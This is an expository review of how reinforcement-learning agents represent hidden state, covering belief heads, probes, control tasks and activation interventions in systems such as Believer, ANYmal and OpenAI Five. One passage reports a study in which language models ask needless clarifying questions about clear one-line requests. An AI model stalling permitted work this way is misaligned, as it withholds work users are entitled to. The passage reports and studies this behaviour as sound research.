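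In the lamp example, the belief loss did not depend on what the agent needed to know. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents Believer, a method designed to avoid this problem. Only the first two of Believer's three phases require state labels in advance.

The first phase learns which parts of the true state matter. Two encoders compress the true state and the observation into 16 numbers each. Another network uses both encodings and the agent's action to predict the immediate reward and the next encodings. The training loss penalizes information passed through the state encoder but not the observation encoder, so anything visible in the observation adds less to the loss if it passes through the observation encoder. The state encoding should therefore end up holding only information that is relevant to reward and missing from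 the observation.

In the second phase, a recurrent network reads the history and learns to generate samples of the state encoding, which represent the belief. Sampling avoids the averaging problem.

In Believer, PPO then trains a policy that receives the current observation and the samples. The reward gradient does not reach the belief network, which Wang and colleagues kept training on state labels from the agent's new episodes. Unlike the Hanabi policy, this policy has no other memory, so all its information about the past comes from the belief.

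The main test is a grid world called Sphinx. One of three boxes contains a reward of 1, and opening any box ends the episode. Approaching a sphinx reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 and reveals the correct box for a single step. An agent that consults the sphinx and remembers the answer gets 0.8, while guessing without consulting it yields 0.33 on average. An agent that consults the sphinx but still guesses gets only about 0.13, so learning from reward tends to make it avoid the sphinx before it learns to use the hint. A state loss trains the agent to predict the true state, and remembering the hint immediately improves that prediction. The policy can then learn to use a belief that already contains the hint.

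Wang and colleagues compared Believer with a recurrent agent that learned from reward alone, a network that predicted future observations and rewards, and two agents that used state labels only in the *critic*, which estimates future reward during training and isn't needed after deployment. When the hint carried no penalty, every method learned a near-optimal policy. With a penalty of 0.2, Believer still learned one, and the better of the two critic-based agents made some progress. At 0.3, only Believer learned to consult the sphinx. The critic-based agents also had state labels, so labels alone don't explain the difference. Believer's pretraining on random play may also have helped.

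Believer did best in all four of the other environments as well:

- In Cookie, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of three corridors, and has to remember where it has looked.
- Lying Sphinx gives a random answer half the time and charges 0.05. If the random answers are spread evenly over the boxes, one hint is right with probability 2/3, and two hints that agree are right with probability 0.89.
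- In NoisyTV Sphinx, the border of the map flashes random colours.
- Escape Room gives the agent a small view of a large hazy room, where statues point towards a portal. None of the other methods reached the portal consistently.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, which showed how much irrelevant state can hurt learning. A version that predicted the whole map image instead of the compressed encoding failed in Sphinx and learned more slowly in Cookie. A Sphinx map has 192 values, nearly all of them visible or unchanging, so a network can predict the image almost perfectly without knowing which box is correct. Removing the penalty on the state encoder badly hurt performance in both environments.

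This restriction makes the belief harder to interpret, because the 16 numbers have no known units and a person cannot read "box 2, 0.94" from them. To inspect the belief, Wang and colleagues retrained Believer with two-number encodings and plotted the samples. The samples formed a separate cluster for each box that the sphinx had revealed, and were spread over all three clusters when the agent had not asked. But the researchers could label the clusters only because they knew what the sphinx had revealed in each episode.

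Believer also depends on the designer's choices. Wang and colleagues did not have to list the relevant variables, but they had to choose how heavily to weight reward prediction when training the encoders. They used a weight of 10 in Sphinx, 100 in Escape Room and 300 in Cookie.

### A walking robot that reconstructs the ground

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) used state labels to train a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot's depth sensors often give misleading readings. Snow can leave its map empty, tall grass looks like a solid obstacle, and a shiny floor can look like a trench.

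They first trained a *teacher* policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, with access to the exact terrain and forces. They then trained a *student* that received only what the real robot would receive, with simulated sensor errors. The student's recurrent encoder produces 120 numbers, which Miki and colleagues call the belief state, and the policy reads these together with the robot's sense of its own joints and movement. The student's loss is

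L = L_imitation + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

Imitation replaces the reward term here. L_imitation is the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's. L_reconstruction is the error of a decoder that uses the belief state to reconstruct 208 terrain heights around the feet and 50 other quantities, including friction and contact forces. The robot can walk without the decoder, but researchers can use it to see what the memory contains.

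The decoder's output is in known units, so the tests are easy to follow. When the robot approached a foam block that looked solid, the decoded ground height at first matched the sensor readings. It dropped once a foot sank into the foam and stayed low after the foot lifted. With a transparent block, the decoded height rose on contact. On a slippery platform, the decoded friction fell and the robot took faster steps.

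The controller completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain loop in 78 minutes without falling, while a hiking planner estimated 76 minutes for a person. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller without vision began to fail at 20 cm. It also walked on flat ground at 1.2 metres per second, compared with the earlier controller's 0.6. The comparisons with the earlier controller measure the benefit of adding vision. Miki and colleagues also tested students without the recurrent memory or without the gate that controls how much sensor data enters the belief state, and both did worse. They didn't test a student without the reconstruction loss, so its contribution is unknown.

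The labels exist only in the simulator, where the decoder's error can be measured. The decoded terrain could still be read on the mountain, but nobody logged the true height of the ground under each foot there, so its accuracy was unknown.

The decoder also gives one height for each point, with no measure of uncertainty. Miki and colleagues report that the robot may step off a narrow cliff because the policy acts as if the ground continues where the robot cannot see it. They suggest that an explicit estimate of uncertainty could lead the robot to test doubtful ground with a foot.

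Imitation may make such behaviour harder to learn, because a teacher that sees the exact terrain has no reason to test it. A teacher in Sphinx that could see the correct box would walk straight to it, and a student copying its actions would never consult the sphinx. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) uses simulated walking tasks to compare this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning without state information. Which method worked better depended on how random the environment's dynamics were. Training the teacher with noise added to its movements sometimes produced a better student.

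### Training on future observations instead

Predicting future observations can also give an agent's memory a dense training signal without state labels. Guo and colleagues trained recurrent networks this way and used state labels only for testing, so the beliefs they found were emergent. But their agents moved at random, so the study does not show whether this training would improve a policy.

With this approach, the designer chooses how far ahead to predict instead of choosing variables. In a maze, the read-out's loss on the agent's position and orientation fell from 0.638 to 0.182 when the network learned to recognise observations up to 30 steps ahead instead of only the next one. On hilly terrain, the loss fell from 3.348 to 1.589.

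Predicting future observations did little to train the networks to keep some useful details. In one nearly symmetrical room, faint pulses of light along the walls were the only clue to which way the agent was facing, and none of the networks used them consistently. A position label would have penalised the resulting errors directly. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that the sphinx's hint helps predict the reward from a box opened several steps later, but not the next observation.

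Allchin tested how much the observations have to reveal. In the divisibility task with k = 5, at each step the agent received an extra symbol, which gave the true remainder 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The agent scored 0.90 with these symbols, and 0.93 when it was also trained to predict them. The gain was larger on episodes longer than those in training, from 0.61 to 0.80. If the symbol never reveals the remainder, predicting it cannot teach the agent anything about the remainder.

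### Which variables to label, and under what conditions

More state information is not always better. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gave the critic selected parts of the true state, without training any belief output. Well-chosen parts matched or beat the full state. The paper proposes a statistical test for choosing these parts before training and another for use afterwards, based on how much they improve the critic's predictions. *PIGDreamer* (2025) claims that training agents to reconstruct the extra information from memory works less reliably when there is too much of it. It instead aligns the agent's internal representation with that of a second model that sees the extra information.

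The form of the belief loss can also cause problems. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) examines an earlier agent, Informed Dreamer, whose training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the extra information rather than the probability itself. This bound is generally loose, meaning it can be well below the true value. Improving the bound therefore need not improve the belief, so the argument that minimising the log loss leads to the posterior doesn't carry over directly.

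A small experiment in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that belief labels can also make an agent more dependent on its training conditions. The agent must guess whether a hidden number is −1 or +1 from noisy readings. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.05 for each further reading. Its memory keeps a running mean and a measure of uncertainty, and the policy takes both as input. One version had an extra loss that pulled these two values towards those of the posterior the simulator calculated.

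Under the training conditions, the extra loss made almost no difference to the average return (0.921 with it and 0.919 without). When Xiao made the readings noisier than any in training, the agent with the extra loss did slightly worse (0.634 compared with 0.650), and its probabilities were less well calibrated. This is weak evidence, since there were only three runs and the gap is about the size of the variation between them, but an effect in this direction is plausible. After a single reading of +1, the probability that +1 is the correct answer is 0.88 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.71 if it is 1.5. An agent that has learned to reproduce the posterior for the lower noise level will be overconfident at the higher one.

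### Whether the policy uses the labelled information

An accurate belief head shows that the information is in the memory, because the head has no other input. The policy may still not use that information. Suppose the head computes its scores as Wm and the policy computes its action scores as Vm, where m is the memory. Adding a vector δ to m, with Wδ ≠ 0 and Vδ = 0, can then change which door the head predicts without changing the agent's action.

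Allchin checked for this by intervening on seven policies trained with the state loss. Each intervention moved the activations along the direction that the probe associated with a different state, to test whether the agent would switch to the action suited to that state. The agent switched in 32% to 68% of cases, depending on the policy, compared with 0% to 21% for random changes of the same size. The policies did use the labelled information, though many interventions failed to produce the predicted action.

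A policy can act badly even when it uses the information about the state in its memory. On a task where a sequence had to end in 1000, an agent trained only for reward scored 0.41 out of 1, although a probe could decode the state well from its memory. Adding a belief head to such an agent would mostly duplicate information it already has.

In both Believer and Xiao's agent, the policy receives information about the past only through the belief, so it is less able to bypass the belief. The policy could still learn to act on the current observation alone, so these designs need interventions too.

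## OpenAI Five: decoding a trained agent's memory and checking the result

Researchers can use a probe instead of a belief head to find out what an agent remembers when it hasn't been trained on state labels. An early large-scale example is OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the program, and *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes small networks trained to read its memory.

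In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, defend bases in opposite corners of a map and destroy each other's towers. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five controls one team with five copies of a recurrent network, one for each hero. Each copy receives about 16,000 numbers at every step, acts 7.5 times a second and has a memory of 4,096 units. The network learned by reinforcement learning, mostly by playing against itself.

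### Labels that decay backwards from an event

Raiman and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent's memory contained information about events far in the future, such as an attack on a particular tower. They trained *hidden state decoders* to predict from the memory which enemy buildings the hero would help destroy, which buildings the team would lose, where the hero would go, and whether it would soon kill or die. The decoders were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with at least one layer between input and output.

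For events such as the fall of a tower, the label at step t is

yₜ = max(γ × yₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ with each step further back. Since 900 steps last two minutes, the label is 0.78 thirty seconds before the event, 0.61 at sixty seconds and 0.47 at ninety.

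The training system sent games to the optimiser in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, while they were still being played. Most slices end before the event that determines their labels, so Raiman and colleagues used the decoder's own prediction at the end of a slice in place of the rest of the game.

During training, information about an event spreads backwards one slice at a time. If a tower falls 150 steps (20 seconds) into the second of two consecutive slices, the labels in that slice rise from γ¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.85 at the start to 1 just before the fall. The first slice contains no fall, so its labels depend on the decoder's prediction at the boundary. If a poorly trained decoder outputs 0.10 there, the label at the start of the first slice is 0.10 × γ²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.08. Training on the second slice moves the boundary prediction towards 0.85, which raises that label towards 0.85 × γ²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.64, the value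 it would have had if the developers had logged the whole game.

These labels make the output harder to interpret than a probability. The log loss pushes the output towards the average label, which combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.47 could mean that an attack is certain to come in 90 seconds or that there is a 60% chance of one in 30 seconds. Berner and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the building predictions are not calibrated probabilities.

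### Attacks predicted 30 to 90 seconds ahead

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games to turn each output into a yes or no. The decoders did better on versions of the agent that had been trained more thoroughly. Their scores for predicting which buildings the team would destroy peaked after about 10,000 versions, while their scores for predicting which buildings it would lose were still rising at the last version, 56,000.

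The researchers also recorded how early each correct prediction appeared, and concluded that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. That range partly reflects the settings they chose. If the threshold were 0.5, for example, an accurate decoder could not predict an attack more than 83 seconds ahead, because its output would be below the threshold even if the attack were certain to happen.

In the second game of the final against the champions, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team approached it 27 seconds later, and by then the decoders were also predicting an attack on a tower in the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend that second tower, and the decoders stopped predicting an attack on it.

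### Did the decoders train the agent?

Raiman and colleagues state that reinforcement learning supervised the agent's parameters and that the event labels supervised the extra predictions. This leaves open whether gradients from the decoders also reached the memory. Berner and colleagues report in an appendix that the decoder for the probability of winning passed gradients to the agent "with a very small weight", for historical reasons, which makes it a weak belief head. The other decoders, including those for towers, used the stop_gradient instruction and were therefore true probes.

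Another decoder predicted each hero's final rank in wealth within the team. The gradient from its training loss was stopped before it reached the agent's weights, but its predictions could still change the course of a game because a hand-written script used them to decide which heroes bought shared items.

The agent's own training also encouraged it to remember something about towers. It was rewarded for destroying them, and one of its outputs used the memory to estimate future reward. The training target for that estimate depended on the total reward that attacks on towers would bring, though no target specified an attack on a particular tower.

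### Checking what the decoder learned by itself

The tower decoders show that the memory and a trained MLP can together predict attacks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that we need to think carefully about what we can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Several checks can narrow the possible interpretations, and the weakest test only the decoder and its training data.

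The simplest check is to shuffle the labels. Researchers would give each recorded memory the attack label from a random moment of a random game and train the decoder again. The labels would then be unrelated to the memories or the time in the game, so the decoder should do no better than guessing. A better score would mean the procedure has a fault, such as test moments that also appear in the training data, which would let the decoder memorise their labels.

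A more selective shuffle can test for a specific shortcut. Towers tend to fall at certain stages of a game, and the agent observes the game clock, so a decoder could do fairly well by reading only the time. If researchers shuffled labels only among moments from the same minute of different games, a decoder trained on the shuffled labels could still use the clock, and its score would show how much the clock contributes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of check to probes on language models' written reasoning, where position in the text was a possible shortcut. Each of its 50 main probes did better than its counterpart trained on labels shuffled within each position.

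An MLP might also be flexible enough to learn almost any rule from a detailed memory. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with *control tasks*, which keep the structure of the real task but make the answers arbitrary. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, and the control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

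Researchers could also train the tower decoder on random labels, assigning "attack" or "no attack" by chance to each combination of hero and minute of play. OpenAI Five supports 17 heroes, so a 45-minute game would have 765 random labels. If the decoder learned these about as well as it learned real attacks, its original score would be weak evidence that the memory represents attacks in any organised way.

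Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so the control rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that the probe may not be solely responsible for success on random labels, because the activations themselves may make such labels easier to learn.

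Researchers can also limit the probe's size. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. A linear tower decoder would need only one weight for each of the 4,096 memory units, plus a constant. But a small probe can miss information that is really there, as Zhang (2026) found in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. Zhang studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games by predicting the next frame. The labels were the true positions of the ball and paddle, taken from the game's working memory. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in the game Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while an MLP reached 0.91. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.)

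Reporting results for both probe sizes is therefore more informative than choosing one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead offers a single measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Under this measure, a probe that needs a complicated rule scores worse than one that reaches the same accuracy with a simple rule.

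### Comparing the memory with other inputs

A stronger check is to train the same decoder on the activations of an untrained network. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes recent observations into its activations, and a decoder may be able to recover them, so this baseline isn't necessarily low (the next section gives measured results for small agents). The difference between the two scores is how much the agent's training contributed. Raiman and colleagues came close to this check when they compared early and late versions of OpenAI Five. The improvement between them is evidence that training made the memory more informative about upcoming attacks.

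Even so, the decoder might be predicting the attack from the current situation. A person who sees four heroes walking towards a damaged tower can predict an attack without knowing anything about their memories. To test this, researchers can train the same decoder directly on OpenAI Five's observations, which include the positions and recent health of visible units. Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison, so they haven't ruled out this explanation for the results behind their claim about planning.

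A language-model study shows how much the comparison can matter. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave models a one-line request and a list of three items, and the model could either act on an item or ask a question. Most models asked too often. When told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, they would ask which draft, even when only one was addressed to Sam. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model was about to ask. Its AUC was about 1.0 (guessing gives 0.5), so it almost always gave a higher score to a case where the model asked than to one where it acted. But on one model, Qwen2.5-3B, a predictor that used only the content of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99.

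The models in that study always chose their most probable reply, so the prompt determined the decision. Zavattari and colleagues concluded that the probe's accuracy was not in itself a finding.

In Zhang's study, comparing linear probes on IRIS's activations with probes on the raw pixels gave opposite results for two objects on the same screen. The pixel probe located the paddle with an R² of 0.9989, so we learn almost nothing about IRIS from the 0.9994 its activations gave. For the ball's horizontal position, the pixels gave −1.31 and IRIS gave 0.85. The ball is visible in the frame, so IRIS had no extra information about its position, but it held that information in a form a linear probe could use. Most of the improvement came from the part of IRIS that compresses each frame, which already gave 0.83. The transformer that predicts the following frames added only 0.02.

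### Information and how easy it is to read

A memory can't contain more information about the true state than the history it comes from, but that information can be much easier to decode from the memory. Suppose a memory stores two sensor readings, each +1 or −1, and we train a linear probe to predict whether they agree. No weighted sum of the two readings separates agreement from disagreement. If the memory also stores their product, which adds no information, the probe can use that number alone, because it is +1 when the readings agree and −1 when they don't.

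So if a decoder has a lower expected log loss on the memory than on the full history, the memory must hold the information in a form the decoder can use better.

Comparing the memory with only the latest observation is a different test, because a memory can hold facts about the past that are no longer visible. To separate remembering from making information easier to read, researchers need two baselines, the latest observation and a decoder powerful enough to process the whole history. The belief networks in Hanabi and Stratego are examples of such decoders.

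An agent's own actions are easier to predict from its memory than from the history. A decoder that starts from the history has to learn the agent's policy before it can predict what the agent will do. A decoder that reads the memory has less to learn, because the agent's network has already done much of the computation.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured this advantage in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A predictor had to name all of an agent's next five actions. The predictor's accuracy on MuZero, which searches with a learned simulator, rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor could also see MuZero's most-visited line of search. For DRC and IMPALA, two agents without a simulator, seeing the internal activations improved accuracy only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest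 that the activations might contain a plan, or might only describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

### A belief or an intended action

A decoder that passes all these checks could still be detecting what the agent is about to do instead of what it represents about the world. In the two-door problem, suppose the agent opens a door as soon as one side leads by two readings. If its memory held only the decision "open left", a probe could still match the exact belief by outputting 0.94 for the left door, because that decision is right 94% of the time.

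One remedy is to test the probe only when the agent is about to take the same action. The agent takes another reading after one "left" reading and after one "right" reading, but the exact belief in the left door is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A probe that can tell these cases apart must be using something other than the next action.

The tower decoder is designed to predict whether a hero will help destroy a tower. In the first game of the final, two heroes attacked a tower, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human players chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Half a minute later, the team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower anyway. The predictions were correct about the heroes, but they would have misled an observer who took them as a forecast of whether the tower would fall.

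Predictions of which buildings the team would lose are better candidates for a belief, because those losses depend mainly on the enemy. The position of an enemy hero in the fog would be a better candidate still. OpenAI Five received the last visible observation of each hidden hero, so a position decoder would have to be more accurate than this old information at moments when the agent was about to take the same action.

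### Shifting, swapping and erasing

To find out what the agent uses, researchers have to intervene on its memory. They often work with a direction d, usually the probe's weights scaled to length 1. The dot product d·m gives the position of memory m along that direction. Three common operations are

- shifting: m′ = m + αd, where α sets the size of the shift;
- swapping: m′ = m + (c − d·m)d, where c is the position found in another case;
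- erasing: m′ = m − (d·m)d, which sets the position to zero.

Researchers can also swap the entire memory. Suppose they copied a hero's memory from a game in which it was about to attack the top tower into a game in which it was defending. If the hero then turned towards the top tower, this would show that the memory affects the decision, but not which part of the memory was responsible, because the two memories differ in thousands of other ways. Swapping only the memory's position along the tower decoder's direction would test the decoder's interpretation.

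Shifting a network's activations along a direction can show that its behaviour is sensitive to that direction. Zhang shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the network's predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. But a larger shift in almost any direction would tend to change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved to the position that the shift implied. Researchers have applied that stricter test to a network trained on Othello moves, and it is much harder to pass by accident.

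Zavattari and colleagues looked for a particular change, from asking an unnecessary question to acting. When a model was about to ask such a question, they moved its activations towards those from cases in which it acted. In one version, they set the position along the probe's direction to the average for those cases. In another, they went past that average by the full distance between the two groups. They applied both versions to five models, and the table shows how often the model acted instead of asking.

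| Model | Set to the average for acting | Set beyond that average | Random direction, set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 12% | 83% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% | 0 of 24 |

The altered models still worked. When the researchers let Qwen2.5-3B write its whole reply, it acted on the correct item in 95% of cases. But the comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks. The two groups have nearly the same average along a random direction, so using one in the procedure barely moves the activations. Nobody tested a random shift as large as the ones in the third column.

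A further control makes the probe's direction harder to interpret. It used a "style" direction, computed from the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. On gemma-2-2b, setting the position along this style direction to the average changed all 76 decisions, while doing the same with the probe's direction changed 9. The direction that most affects that model's decisions may therefore have more to do with the form of the reply than with the request.

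Erasing a direction tests whether a model's behaviour depends on it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had language models exchange messages and then choose between two actions in a repeated game. They found the direction that separates messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones, and erased it in layer 22 of a Qwen model at every choice of action. The share of rounds in which the model switched actions rose from 6% to 70%. The model remained confident in each choice, so the erasure had not just made its play random. But the researchers didn't erase random directions for comparison, and they say the result does not show that this direction is special.

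An altered action becomes part of the history, so the rest of the game develops differently. Lorè and colleagues let the models play on from their altered actions to capture this effect. In Dota 2, this effect would make a late result hard to interpret. If an intervention made a hero take a few steps towards a tower, the hero would see different things from then on and might attack because of what it saw.

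### Why an intervention can mislead

Changing one position while leaving the rest of the memory alone can produce activations that never occur naturally. The network may respond to them through connections that it doesn't otherwise use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such activations are common across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15. When Zavattari and colleagues kept the position at its average value for acting, only 12% to 20% of decisions changed in four of the five models. The much higher rates came from values beyond that average.

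Erasing has the same problem, since zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If the natural positions along a direction lie between 8 and 12, setting the position to 0 creates a memory the network has never processed.

Researchers can measure how unusual an altered activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records normal activations and calculates

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

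where a is the altered activation, μ is the average and Σ describes how the activations vary together. For a single number, D is the distance from the average in standard deviations. The library flags values above 2 by default, and treats a flagged activation as a serious problem only if it also has a sizeable effect on the output. The threshold has to suit the number of dimensions. If a memory of 4,096 units follows a bell-shaped distribution, a perfectly ordinary activation has a D of about √4096 = 64.

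Redundant copies cause the opposite error, in which an intervention has no effect even though the agent uses the information. OpenAI Five has a separate memory for each of its five heroes, and all five memories receive nearly the same observations. If researchers erased a planned attack from one memory, the other four heroes could still attack, and the fifth could work out from its next observation that an attack was under way.

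The same doubt applies to another result of Zavattari and colleagues. They trained a second probe to read whether the request was ambiguous. They call this reading the model's belief, although everything relevant is visible in the prompt. In four of the five models, the probe clearly read "unambiguous" even when the model went on to ask. In two of these models, they tested whether changing the reading affected the decision to ask. Setting it to "strongly unambiguous" prevented at most 1 question in 74, and setting it to "strongly ambiguous" produced only 1 question in 25 cases. They conclude that the models know the request is clear and ask anyway.

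That is a plausible explanation, but they changed only the last position in the prompt. The model could still have gotten the same information from its activations at earlier words, or from a part of the last position that the probe didn't read. In Phi-4, the probe's readings were much closer to "ambiguous" when the model asked unnecessary questions, so those questions may reflect real uncertainty.

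### A Sokoban agent that passes several tests

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined probes and interventions on a DRC agent, a type that Chung and colleagues had studied. Its memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The researchers used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The labels, which could also be "never", came from what the agent did later in the episode.

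The main probes were linear and read only the memory's 32 numbers for a given square. With five possible answers, each probe had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a route itself. These probes did far better than equally small ones that read the raw board. Letting the probes read the surrounding squares as well improved the raw-board probes a lot but the memory probes hardly at all, because information about the route was already present at each square of the memory.

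This result is compatible with the moderate gains that Chung and colleagues found for the same type of agent. Their predictor was a large network that saw the whole board, so it could work out much of the agent's behaviour by itself. A probe that sees only one square of the raw board can't do this, so Bush and colleagues' comparison shows that the agent has done the computation. Chung and colleagues' earlier comparison shows how much an outside observer gains from reading the result of that computation.

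The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent's memory first contained a short route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. By changing the representations of these routes, Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out routes that the researchers had chosen. The change in behaviour was specific and matched the probe's interpretation, which makes it much better evidence than finding that a larger shift produces a larger change in output.

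The decoded information is a plan, because the labels describe the agent's future moves and their effects on the boxes. The Sokoban board is fully visible, so the agent had no unseen state to track. A comparable test of a belief requires an environment that hides part of its state.

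## Agents trained only on reward: how closely their memory tracks the exact belief

When an environment with partly hidden state is small enough, researchers can compute the exact belief at every step and compare it with a network's memory. The exact belief also limits how accurately any probe can predict the true state. Three studies compared memory with the exact belief in networks that received no state labels.

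### Waiting for a reward that may not come

Hennig and colleagues used a task that neuroscientists had designed for mice. The mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. At least two more seconds pass before the next odour. In one version, every odour leads to a reward, while in the other, 10% of the rewards are omitted without any signal. In that version, a mouse that has smelled the odour and received nothing may still be waiting for a reward, or may already be waiting for the next odour.

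In the version with missing rewards, the exact belief that a reward is on its way starts at 0.9. About 41% of rewards come more than two seconds after the odour, so after two seconds without one the belief is

0.9 × 0.41 ÷ (0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1) ≈ 0.79

After 2.8 seconds without a reward, the probability that one is still coming is 0. The true state also includes how far the current wait has progressed. Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 0.2 seconds, which gave 14 states for the wait for a reward and 11 for the wait for an odour. The exact belief is therefore a list of 25 probabilities.

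The researchers trained recurrent networks with 50 units that received only the odour and reward signals. Each network learned to output a single number V, the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Training reduced the square of the prediction error

r + 0.93 × V′ − V

where r is the reward and V′ is the network's prediction one step later. No part of this target mentions a belief.

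These networks take no actions and cannot affect when odours or rewards arrive, so they are not full agents. This simplifies the analysis, because without actions the correct value is a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities in the exact belief. Hennig and colleagues could therefore build a rival model that computed the exact belief from the known dynamics and learned only the 25 weights.

After training, the network and the rival model made nearly identical prediction errors. Both also reproduced a pattern in the mice's dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles such errors. When every odour led to a reward, later rewards produced smaller responses, because the reward became more expected as the wait went on. When some rewards were omitted, later rewards produced larger responses, because the belief that a reward was coming had weakened during the wait. Neuroscientists had treated this pattern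 as indirect evidence that animals compute beliefs, but the network reproduced it without being trained to compute any, so the pattern cannot settle whether animals do.

### What a linear readout recovers

Hennig and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 50 units to the 25 probabilities and tested it on new trials. The table shows what share of the variance in the exact belief the map explained, averaged over 12 networks for each version of the task.

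| | Every odour rewarded | 10% of rewards missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| The same networks before training | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Training the network to predict one number let a linear map recover more of the 25-number belief from its memory. But the untrained network already reached well over half of the trained score, because a random recurrent network keeps traces of recent inputs. Even after training, the map left at least a third of the belief's variance unexplained.

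The researchers also trained linear probes, with the log loss, to predict the true state. These came close to the limit set by the exact belief and did much better than probes on untrained networks. The two results are compatible because a probe of this kind passes its scores through a softmax, which can turn gradual changes in the memory into sharp probabilities, while a plain linear map cannot. This probably explains why the probes came so close to the limit.

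Before fitting either readout, Hennig and colleagues added a little noise to the memory. The same inputs produce exactly the same activations, so without noise a readout could rely on differences too small to be meaningful.

### How the memory changes when nothing happens

A further experiment by Hennig and colleagues showed that a good readout doesn't prove that training taught the memory to track the belief. They left the recurrent weights at random values and trained only the weights that compute value from the memory. With a suitable scale for the random weights, these networks predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and readouts could also recover the exact belief and the true state from them.

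The researchers therefore compared how the memory and the exact belief change over time. Once the minimum wait for an odour is over, the odour is equally likely to arrive at every step, so the exact belief stays at a resting point until an odour moves it away. If the task omits some rewards and none arrives, the belief returns to that point just after the 14th step, when a reward is no longer possible. After a reward, it returns just after the 10th step.

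Hennig and colleagues let each network settle, gave it a single odour or reward, and counted the steps until its memory returned to its resting point. Every trained network took longer to return after an odour than after a reward, as the exact belief does. Untrained, random networks did not show this pattern, and those that predicted value best took about 200 steps to return after either event.

The networks trained with a reward on every trial all took longer to return after an odour than any of those trained with missing rewards. The first group's training included no missing rewards, so it did not determine what should happen after the 14th step. The exact belief is also undefined after that step if no reward has arrived, because the assumed dynamics make this impossible.

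A second mouse task used a hidden reward size, either 1 or 10 microlitres, chosen at random for each block of five trials. In an example network, the memory settled in a different place for each size, as the exact belief would. If the researchers withheld all signals for long enough, the memory drifted back to a single resting point, while the exact belief would have stayed where it was. But the two places remained distinct over the range of waits used in training, so the network kept track of the reward size for as long as its predictions had required.

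### Two units can be enough

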